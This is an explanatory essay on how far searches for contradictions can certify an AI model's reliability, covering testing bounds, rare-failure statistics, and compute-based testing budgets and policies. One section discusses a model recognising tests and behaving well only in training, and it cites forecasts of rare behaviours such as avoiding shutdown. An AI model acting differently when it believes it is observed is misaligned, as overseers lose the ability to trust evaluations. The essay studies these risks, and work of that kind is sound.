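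That tester chooses all its queries in advance, and for years nobody knew whether a guided search could use fewer. The proven minimum for guided search was about n^(1/4) queries, then n^(1/3). In November 2025, *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) raised it to n^(1/2 − c) for any c above zero, nearly matching that tester's count.

The proof uses two families of functions that are hard to tell apart. In both, a huge number of random conditions sort the cases into categories. In the monotone family, every category has a fixed decision. In the other family, the decision depends on one secret fact, and in about half of the categories that fact changes the decision in the wrong direction. A search can tell the families apart only by comparing two cases in the same category that differ in the secret fact. Changing many more than √n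 facts at once almost always moves the case out of its category, so each query tests roughly √n of the n candidates, and it takes about √n queries to test them all. In an older construction, a guided search could first learn which facts didn't affect the category and then change far more of them at a time. The new construction uses many layers of conditions to remove nearly all of that advantage.

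Their bound gets close to √n only for functions that are very slightly non-monotone, so a faster tester remained possible at, say, ε = 0.1%. A month later, *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (Minzer, 2025) ruled out most of that possible speedup. Minzer uses a monotone rule to combine the function's decisions on many separate cases, so that a slightly faulty function produces a badly faulty combination. A fast tester for badly faulty functions would therefore also detect slightly faulty ones quickly, which the November result rules out.

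### Small changes to the rule

According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), guided queries commonly do no better than unguided ones in property testing. An exception is unateness, which requires each fact to push the decision in only one direction but doesn't fix which. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) lists the known bounds: a guided search needs about n^(2/3) queries and an unguided one about n.

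Another variant concerns auctions, where a bidder who raises a bid shouldn't receive less. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) proves that testing this for n bidders takes at least on the order of n/ε queries, even with guidance. The rule applies to each bidder separately, and detecting a violation requires two queries that differ only in one bidder's bid. With q queries, a tester can make that comparison for at most q − 1 bidders.

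The table gives rough query counts at a fixed ε, leaving out constants and logarithms, with the value for n = 10,000 in brackets:

| Rule | Unguided search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | doesn't depend on n | doesn't depend on n |
| Monotonicity | √n (100) | almost √n (100) |
| Unateness | n (10,000) | n^(2/3) (460) |
| Each bidder's own bid | at least n (10,000) | at least n (10,000) |

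These bounds depend on the rule, the size of the inputs and ε. The model's capability matters only through these quantities, so a novice and a superhuman system that are equally far from satisfying a rule have the same bound. A better model usually has a smaller ε, and it may also accept longer inputs, which raises n. The choice of rule can matter more than either. At n = 10,000, moving from monotonicity to the bidding rule raises the minimum number of queries about as much as a hundredfold fall in ε would.

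These limits apply to the hardest function at a given distance, and violations in a real model may be much easier to find. The backwards fact in the bail example would take 10,000 random tests to find, but a lawyer might guess it in five tries.

### Almost consistent models

Testers are guaranteed to recognise only functions that satisfy a rule perfectly and functions that are at least ε-far from it. Good models fall between the two. Leela's evaluations of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.01% of pairs, so changing 0.005% of its answers would remove every difference above that threshold. A tester built for ε = 1% may therefore accept or reject Leela without violating its guarantee. Setting ε to 0.005% would make the guarantee cover Leela, but it would also make the minimum number of queries 200 times as high.

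A tolerant tester accepts models that are close enough to consistent and rejects the rest, which amounts to estimating how far a function is from the property. This can take vastly more queries than ordinary testing. For monotonicity, Chen, De and colleagues prove that the number of queries an unguided tolerant tester needs grows at least as fast as 2 to the power n^(1/4), up to a constant in the exponent, even when the gap between "close enough" and "too far" is a fixed share of all inputs. The best known method takes about 2 to the power √n queries, while ordinary testing takes only about √n.

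About 10,000 random tests are still enough to measure a violation rate of 1% to within about a tenth of a percentage point, whatever n is. But it is hard to learn how many answers are wrong. If the edge tester fails at a rate r, the distance from monotone can be anything from about r/2 to nr. With 100 facts and a failure rate of 0.1%, between 0.05% and 10% of the model's decisions might have to change. A low violation rate on a check like this therefore sets only a loose limit on the share of wrong answers, although for mirroring or negation that share is always proportional to the violation rate.

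### When the computing is the hard part

A developer can get around limits on queries by reading the model's weights, or by collecting all its answers first and analysing them afterwards. Both approaches are limited by computing time instead, because the underlying problems are NP-hard. An efficient method for them, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, could also be used to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

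*Reluplex* (2017) proves this kind of hardness for verifying even simple properties of neural networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. One such property is invariance, meaning that small changes to an input never change the answer. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations that are easy to solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations.

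The same paper introduces an algorithm that avoids trying most of them. It first solves the linear part of the problem without the on-off constraints, then uses the result to work out that many units can only be in one state. It considers both states of a unit only when it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that in many cases the algorithm never has to. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that this was enough to verify properties of 45 networks designed for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 units, which is tiny compared with a language model. NP-hardness means that no known method is fast on all networks, but some networks can still be easy to verify.

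As Fluri and colleagues point out, a single violation is enough to prove a model inconsistent, but proving it consistent requires an argument about every input. The number of cases to consider can double with each unit added, so a larger model could become much harder to certify while its violations become no harder to find.

Probabilities raise a similar problem even when the tester already has every answer. Suppose three courts will each rule yes or no on a question, and a model gives a 90% chance that courts A and B will disagree, 90% that B and C will, and 90% that A and C will. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but the three together are inconsistent. With only two possible rulings, at least two courts must agree, so at most two of the three disagreements can happen. Their probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 2, but here they add up to 2.7. Someone who sold a bet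 paying $1 on each disagreement, at the model's prices, would collect $2.70, pay out at most $2, and keep at least 70 cents.

A set of probabilities is coherent if no such sure profit exists. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) uses a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti to explain that a set is coherent exactly when some assignment of probabilities to complete descriptions of the world produces all the given numbers. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ descriptions. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short proof that checking coherence is NP-hard. If every given probability is 1, the problem is whether all the statements can be true together, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

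Consistency checks for forecasters avoid this by looking at a few statements at a time. A computer can go through the eight possible outcomes for three courts instantly. But a set of forecasts can pass every check on two or three statements and still be contradictory as a whole. Confirming such a contradiction can also be hard, because the trader has to show that the bets make money in every possible world.

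### Markets that no efficient trader can beat

Perfect coherence is too much to demand of anyone reasoning about mathematics. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can find bets that are sure to win, so only a reasoner who knew every logical truth would be safe. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) looked for a weaker standard that an algorithm could meet.

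Their algorithm publishes a price each day for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so the price serves as a probability. A slow proof process releases new theorems over time. Traders buy and sell at the published prices, but each must compute its orders in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

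A trader exploits the market if its possible gains have no limit while its net worth stays above some fixed level on every assessment that the theorems so far allow. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk a limited sum until the proof arrived and then gain 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for a total of $5. If a theorem then shows that at least one sentence is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in total.

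A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by building it. The algorithm in effect runs the traders itself, adding more each day, and finds prices at which their combined strategy has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

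The prices become coherent in the limit, but they are incoherent on every day before it. By any given day, the algorithm has set prices for only finitely many sentences and gives all the others a price of 0. Infinitely many of those other sentences have negations that are also priced at 0, although one sentence in each pair must be true. A trader who found such a pair could buy both sentences for nothing and be certain of $1.

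However, no efficient trader can profit from them without limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, gives the intuition. If an efficient method could keep finding a pattern that the prices don't reflect, some trader would use it to exploit the market, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

Suppose a checker weaker than the model follows an efficient method for choosing sentences and their negations, and counts a contradiction only if it guarantees a profit of at least 0.01, the threshold that Paleka and colleagues used for forecasters. If the checker kept finding contradictions forever, its profits would grow without limit, so against a logical inductor it must stop after finding finitely many, even though infinitely many remain. Another efficient method might find some more before it also stopped. A checker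 that could use more than polynomial time might go on finding them.

The theorem doesn't specify when the checker would run out of contradictions to find. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their bounds on convergence are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. The algorithm also has a great advantage over the checkers because it can run all of them. Nobody trains language models against every efficient checker, and simple checks still often find contradictions in these models' answers. But a developer who trained a model on a fixed set of consistency checks would do a small part of what the algorithm does, and those checks might stop finding contradictions while others still could.

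## What does it show when a search finds nothing?

A search that finds no contradictions puts an upper limit on how common they are, but that limit is never zero. Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's evaluations of 400,000 positions with its evaluations of their mirror images, and no pair differed by more than 0.75. This rules out frequent failures of that size, but it allows for more rare ones than most people would guess.

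### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each independent test with probability p. The chance that it passes all n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

When np = 3, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. So if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, a clean result would occur at most about 5% of the time. After n clean tests, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

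For Leela, the limit is 3/400,000, or 7.5 in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would still produce about 7,500 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take testing 3 billion positions without finding a failure, 7,500 times as many positions as Fluri's group used.

The true rate may be far below the limit. In the sphere experiment described earlier, 20 million tests without an error put the limit at 1.5 in 10 million, while the researchers estimated the true rate at 1 in 100 billion or less. A rate well below the limit can still matter. If Leela failed on one position in a million, a sample of 400,000 would contain no failures about two times in three, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

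### When the limit doesn't hold

The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests, which for Leela means middle-game positions from master-level games. Suppose Leela fails on one in ten positions of some odd kind, and that such positions make up one in 100,000 positions in master games but one in 100 of the puzzles that people later give it. The failure rate is then one in a million in the test and one in a thousand in use. The test would probably find no failures, but a billion puzzles would produce about a million.

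If no input is more than k times as likely to appear in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test, though testers rarely know k. In this example k is 1,000, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 7.5 in a million in the test to 7.5 in a thousand in use.

Even a small change in the source of test questions can affect a language model's results. Lunardi and colleagues found that scores fell significantly when they reworded benchmark questions, although the ranking of the 34 models stayed fairly stable. A failure rate measured on the original wording would underestimate how often the models fail for people who phrase questions their own way.

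The limit is no use against an opponent who chooses the inputs. One bad position in a billion is enough if the opponent can find it and steer every game towards it. For the same reason, guided search can find violations after a random sample has found none. In Leela, the genetic algorithm found a larger discrepancy than random sampling had.

Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 400,000 positions came from 10,000 games, 40 from each, and a failure tended to affect either every position in a game or none. The sample would then provide about as much evidence as 10,000 independent tests, and the limit would be 40 times as high, at 3 in 10,000.

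A guided search deliberately chooses each test based on earlier ones, so its tests aren't independent. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* examines this problem in fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It concludes that when a fuzzing tool uses feedback from earlier inputs, testers can't directly estimate the risk that remains after a search finds no errors.

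### How much a failed search counts

A failed search is evidence that violations don't exist only if it would probably have found them. Suppose that before the search we give a probability of π that serious violations exist, and that the search would find one with probability s if they did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they exist after the search has found nothing is

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π).

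Suppose a strong searcher has s = 95% and a weak one has s = 10%. If the 
probability that a violation exists starts at 50%, a failed search by the strong searcher lowers it to about 5%, while one by the weak searcher lowers it only to 47%. If it starts at 90%, it falls to 31% after the strong searcher fails and 89% after the weak one does. About 28 independent failures by weak searchers would be as informative as one by the strong searcher, since 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05. Running the same weak searcher 28 times probably wouldn't be, because it may miss the same things every time.

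Testers often don't know how strong their search is, and this uncertainty can largely determine how much a clean result shows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that s is 95% and a 20% chance that it is only 10%. The search then misses existing violations 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 22% of the time. If we start with a 50% chance that violations exist, a clean result lowers it to 18%, and most of that 18% comes from the possibility that s is only 10%.

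For random search, s = 1 − e^(−np), so its strength depends on the violation rate as well as the number of tests. With 400,000 tests, s is 95% at a rate of 7.5 in a million, 33% at one in a million and 0.04% at one in a billion. A search of fixed size therefore becomes weaker evidence as models improve, and one that was strong enough to find an older model's faults may have almost no chance of finding its successor's.

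### Planting known faults

Testers can measure s by planting faults and counting how many the searcher finds. For example, a short program could pass on the chess engine Leela's evaluations but shift them by 0.8 whenever White has a knight in a certain corner. This breaks the mirroring rule, because in the mirrored position the knight belongs to Black and the program makes no shift. Testers could then use rarer triggers to learn how rare a fault must be before the search misses it.

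Planted faults also expose a broken test. If a programming mistake left the mirrored boards unchanged, every position would pass, including those with planted faults, and the tester would notice. Computing has become cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests are now feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging the outputs matter more than they used to.

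Measuring a searcher involves sampling error too. One that finds all 20 planted faults could still miss up to about 14% of similar faults, at 95% confidence. (The rule of three gives 15%, because the approximation is slightly off for so few tests.)

A more serious worry is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used a benchmark of 25 real programs, each with at least one known security flaw, and recorded how long a fuzzing tool took to find the flaws. Some take weeks to find. They are more realistic than anything a tester would invent, but someone had already found each one, so the benchmark can't include flaws that nobody has found yet.

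### Why testing can't certify very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence a clean test should give someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

One way to derive the formula is to treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test. The chance of t₀ clean hours at rate λ is e^(−λt₀), so after the test each rate has a weight proportional to that chance. Averaging the chance of t more clean hours, e^(−λt), with these weights gives the formula.

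The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If we count positions instead of hours, someone who knew nothing else about Leela should give even odds that another 400,000 positions would include a discrepancy above 0.75.

The most often quoted requirement for passenger aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A tester with no prior opinion about a system would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would run for another billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that the system will last a million must essentially have believed it would before starting, so their confidence comes almost entirely from that belief rather than from the test.

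Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

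Other engineers have cited the 1993 paper as if it set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading in their 2011 article, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They would now pay more attention to the chance that a program has no faults, a possibility to which the formula above gives no weight. Someone with good reason to put that chance at 50%, perhaps from a mathematical proof, would give the program at least a 50% chance of never failing, however many more times it is used. This argument doesn't help Leela on the mirroring check, because we already know that Leela fails the check at lower thresholds.

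### Estimating what nobody has found yet

A tester who has found some violations can divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind. Suppose 1,000 tests of a forecaster reveal 12 kinds of violation, five of which appear only once. The chance of a new kind is then about 5/1,000, so finding one should take around 200 more tests.

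A kind of violation that occurs on a share q of tests appears exactly once in n tests with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the first n − 1 tests miss this kind and the nth finds it. Summing over all kinds gives the chance that the nth test reveals a new kind.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who broke German naval codes during the Second World War. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species their samples missed, and *STADS* (2018) applies these to software testing.

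If a search finds no violations, no kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Software testers avoid this problem by counting the parts of the program's code that their inputs reach. If new inputs still often reach code that no earlier input reached, that code may contain undiscovered bugs. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) use the chance of reaching new code as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug.

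They also show how the usual estimate can go wrong. In their example, the first 99 tests leave 4 pieces of code that only one test has reached. The 100th test takes a rarely used path, and the number jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece of code, which gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. On real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth. The correction would matter for consistency checks too, since a single wrong answer can contradict many others.

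A language model runs much the same code for every question, so its testers would need something else to count. They could, for example, count kinds of small discrepancy, but the estimate would then depend on how narrowly they defined each kind.

The amount of searching needed for each new discovery also grows quickly. Böhme and Falk analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 programs, totalling more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a search finds the same flaws in half the time. But finding one more flaw in the same time might take twice as many machines, and the one after that twice as many again. We would expect this if flaws that occur once in a million inputs were about as numerous as those that occur once in two million, once in four million and so on, because each doubling of the search would reach one more group.

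Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five more critical ones. By their law, an attacker with 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in the same time. That is reassuring about an attacker with twice as many machines as the defender, but many rarer bugs could remain. Finding more bugs probably takes even more machines than the law predicts, because Böhme and Falk rescaled the times recorded in real runs instead of running the extra machines, which assumes that the machines cooperate perfectly.

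### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that finds no violations can still contain near misses, which the rule of three ignores. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses to forecast how models would behave over many more queries than a developer can test. For each query, they measured the probability of an unwanted response, which can be one in a million even if every response so far has been harmless.

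Let Q(n) be the probability for the riskiest of n queries. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) often falls roughly as a power of n. They fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries then cuts −ln Q by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, −ln Q will be 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

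In tests of whether models would give out dangerous information, the group used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% across all the sizes and models they tried. The average error across all those settings was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the riskiest. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average.

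Like the rule of three, these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the ones already tested. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets of queries from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour. They also explain that guided search can't simply replace forecasting, because it may miss a behaviour by searching in the wrong place, or find one so rare that it would never come up in practice.

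The same approach might work for contradictions, since a tester can record how close each pair of answers came to the threshold. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to estimate the chance that at least one of n future queries will exceed a given level of risk. If a share q of queries exceeds that level, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, if one query in 100,000 exceeds it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100,000 queries will.

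Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate even lower probabilities. They took very small models, with one to four layers, and chose outputs that occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They then tested how well each method could estimate those rates from 65,536 runs, in which random search would usually miss any given one of these outputs.

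The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to trigger the output and then corrects for that selection. If a tester makes certain inputs 10,000 times as common as they really are, and 2% of the tests on them produce the output, those inputs contribute 0.02/10,000, or two in a million, to the true rate. Another kind of method fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then estimates how much of the tail would produce the output, without searching for triggering inputs. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

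Importance sampling fails when the tester can't find any triggering inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest outputs, and the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of why zero can be wrong. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Failing to find one is therefore no evidence that none exists, and it is still easy to calculate how often that output should occur.

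### Correct, consistently wrong or aware of the test

Even a very strong search that finds no contradictions doesn't prove that a model is correct. The model's errors might be consistent with each other, or it might behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

More searching can't separate correct answers from consistent errors. Suppose that, before the search, we think there is a 50% chance that a model is correct, a 10% chance that it is consistently wrong and a 40% chance that it is inconsistent. If a search with s = 95% finds nothing, these become 81%, 16% and 3%. Both consistent possibilities have become more likely, but the model is still five times as likely to be correct as consistently wrong. That ratio will stay the same however many more of these tests the model passes.

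Some recent evidence supports the favourable reading. In the 2025 replication study, Stockfish eventually became consistent on all the realistic positions as it searched deeper, and the more consistent forecasters in Paleka's study tended to be more accurate. Neither result shows that a particular answer with no detected violations is right.

Consistent errors are easy to find in models that researchers have already studied. KataGo's overconfident estimates during a ring attack often agreed until just before the capture, so comparing them earlier would not have exposed the error. The models in Lunardi's study that seem to pick the same option every time are another example.

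Littlewood and Strigini describe a related problem with programs that separate teams write for the same task. In experiments, these programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Engineers had hoped the programs would fail on different inputs, so that comparing their outputs would expose most errors. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each of two programs independently fails on half of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If the failures were unrelated across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0025% of them, but both fail on 0.25%, 100 times as many. Similarly, a language model may make the same error on two wordings of a hard question, and a consistency check detects the error only when the two answers conflict.

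Leela receives only a chess position, so awareness of the test isn't a concern. A language model sees the wording of every question, and thousands of similar questions about unlikely events might look like a test. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model could look for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behave well only in training. They offer this as a reason to study rare outputs, but their experiments don't test for it. They suggest estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic on a range of inputs broad enough to include, with at least a small probability, anything it might meet in use. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

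Planting ordinary faults wouldn't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because those faults appear in tests and in real use alike. A tester could instead run the same consistency checks on questions that users have asked. If the model contradicted itself on 2% of those and on 0.1% of the test questions, it might have recognised the test, or the users' questions might be harder. Rewriting the test questions in the style of real ones, without changing what they ask, would help distinguish these explanations.

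## Should search budgets grow with a model's training compute?

Violations become rarer as models improve, so a search of fixed size finds fewer of them. To learn as much about each new model as about the last, a developer has to search more. Training compute is a convenient basis for deciding how much more, since developers already measure it and some laws already refer to it.

### A rule for the budget

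Let C be the compute that goes into making a model better. Suppose the violation rate falls in proportion to C^(−a), and each test takes compute in proportion to C^b. The number of random tests per violation then grows as C^a. Multiplying it by the compute per test gives the search budget B that keeps the expected number of findings constant:

B = K · C^(a + b).

K depends on the check, the threshold and the number of findings the tester wants. One reason to keep the number of findings constant is that measuring a violation rate to within about 10% takes about 100 findings, however rare violations are.

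The required search budget, as a share of training compute C, scales as C^(a + b − 1), so a fixed percentage of C remains sufficient only if a + b is 1 or less.

For Leela's recommended moves, a was between 0.5 and 0.9 and b was 1. This is what would happen to a tester who expected 10 violations at the start and always received the same percentage:

| Increase in compute | Budget needed for 10 violations | Violations expected with a fixed percentage |
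|---|---|---|
| none | 1× | 10 |
| 10× | 32× to 79× | 3.2 to 1.3 |
| 100× | 1,000× to 6,300× | 1.0 to 0.16 |

After a hundredfold increase, this tester would have a 37% to 85% chance of finding nothing at all.

However, the chess exponents concern thinking time, and training compute affects the compute needed per query less directly. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, while the compute per query depends mainly on the number of parameters. If a developer doubles both parameters and data, training compute quadruples but each query takes only twice as much compute, so b = 0.5. If the developer adds only data, b = 0. A search budget set at a fixed percentage of training compute then grows fast enough if a is at most 0.5 in the first case, or 1 in the second.

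There is little evidence about the value of a for training compute. Among the Qwen3 models, unstable answers to school maths problems fell with an exponent of about 0.27 as the number of parameters grew. If all the models trained on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to parameters, so a is about 0.27 and b is 1. A model with ten times the training compute would then need about 19 times the search budget, which would nearly double the budget as a share of training compute. If the amount of text had also grown, a would probably have been different and b lower, and the share might have fallen.

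The most direct comparison with training compute comes from Go, though it involves exploits instead of single contradictions. The ring attacks on four successive versions of KataGo took between 9% and 13% of the compute used to train each version, while that training compute nearly doubled. A budget of 15% of training compute would have covered all four attacks, although the later ones won less often. It would have been far too small for the transformer program, where retuning an existing adversary took 73% as much compute as training the program. A percentage rule therefore needs an absolute minimum, or models trained with little compute will get almost no testing.

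### Better searches and cheaper testers

A guided search that needs a ninth as many tests lowers K but doesn't change the exponents. With b = 1, a fixed percentage of training compute that was just sufficient for random search would stay sufficient until compute had grown 12-fold if a = 0.9, or 81-fold if a = 0.5. After that, it would be too small. To prevent this, the advantage of guided search would have to grow at least as fast as C^(a + b − 1). The chess and Go experiments don't show whether it does.

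Automated testers lower the cost by replacing people's time. Suppose each test takes $2 of a person's time and 1 cent of computing, and finding a violation takes 500 tests. This costs $1,005 by hand and about $5 with a cheap automated tester. If training compute C then grows a hundredfold, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, finding a violation takes 5,000 tests, each with $1 of computing, so it costs $15,000 by hand and $5,000 with automation. Automation is still cheaper, but its cost has risen 1,000-fold, compared with 15-fold for testing by hand. The budget grows roughly as C^a while people's time makes up most of the cost, and as C^(a + b) once computing does.

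Vetting can make the search labor-intensive again. If genuine violations became ten times rarer than in the study by Cho and colleagues while false alarms stayed as common per test, the share of reports that were genuine would fall from about 62% to 14%. A person would have to read about seven reports per real violation, up from 1.6. As violations became still rarer, the vetting time per real violation would grow almost as fast as the number of tests needed to find one.

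### Aiming for a bounded risk

Instead of looking for a constant number of violations, a developer could try to show that the violation rate is below some fixed limit r. By the rule of three, 3/r tests with no violations are enough for 95% confidence on inputs from the same source. For a limit of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 tests for every model, however capable. Because the number of tests is fixed, the budget grows only with the compute per test, as C^b, so a fixed percentage of training compute is enough whenever b is 1 or less.

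A fixed rate allows more failures as a model gets more use, though. If people will use a model U times and the developer will accept F failures, the limit on the rate is F/U, and the number of clean tests is

n = 3U/F.

With a billion uses and 10 acceptable failures, this comes to 300 million tests. Each consistency test takes at least two queries, so testing would take about 60% as much compute as the use itself if the queries were of similar length. By this standard, the budget should depend on how much people use the model, and training compute matters only if it affects how much compute each query takes. Testing a chatbot this much would take a lot of compute, but it could be reasonable for a system that makes a few thousand important decisions a year.

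### Compute as a signal to test

Existing policies mostly use training compute to decide when to test or which models to test. They mostly concern dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them rather than contradictions, but the problem of matching effort to a growing model is the same.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months. Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as the amount of computation, so a training technique that gives the same result as twice the compute doubles it. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements made after the main training, such as better tools.

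Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level in one round. The next round comes after a fourfold increase, which leaves room for a further increase of 6/4 = 1.5 times while the tests are running.

Such a schedule adds only about five rounds of testing over a thousandfold increase in effective compute, one for each fourfold increase. If a and b were the same as for Leela, each round would have to be 8 to 14 times as large as the last to find the same number of violations. A developer that ran the same tests each round would find fewer and fewer violations.

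Anthropic also found that teams had been putting frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods, so in October 2024 it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. According to a review from the same month in its online policy log (Anthropic, 2026), one round had finished three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, and tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

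Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, replaces the fourfold trigger with a regular schedule and a judgment about capability. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must explain how the model changes the analysis. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

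The EU uses training compute to decide which models face stricter duties. *Article 51* of its AI Act, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which places the model in the Act's "systemic risk" category. The Act doesn't require a larger testing budget for a model far above the threshold than for one just above it.

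The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, requires developers to run light tests at "trigger points" during development. They may define these points by training compute, but also by time, stage of development, who has access to the model or how much compute it uses to answer. They must describe and justify the points they choose, and carry out a fuller assessment before the model goes on the market.

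American state laws use compute in a similar way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says that company policies of this kind were a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't set a testing budget. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

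### Rules on how much to test

The EU's Code says at least 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Evaluators must also have "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but it doesn't say how much compute that is.

A fixed period limits people's work more than it limits a computer's. In Ziegler's study, contractors with a tool took an average of 26 minutes to find each failure in an adversarially trained model. At that rate, one person working 160 hours over 20 business days would find about 370 failures, but fewer than four in a model 100 times as hard to fault. An automated search can make up for a short period by using more machines. The adversary that first beat KataGo with search took 2,223 GPU-days, which would fit into the 28 calendar days if about 80 GPUs ran throughout. How much an outside tester can do in that time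 therefore depends heavily on what "adequate" means.

Anthropic's first policy made the clearest link between testing effort and training cost. Under that policy, a model counted as having a dangerous ability if extra work, such as further training or giving the model tools, could bring it out for less than 1% of the model's total training cost. To rule the ability out, a tester would in principle have to try methods costing up to that amount, which would be $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

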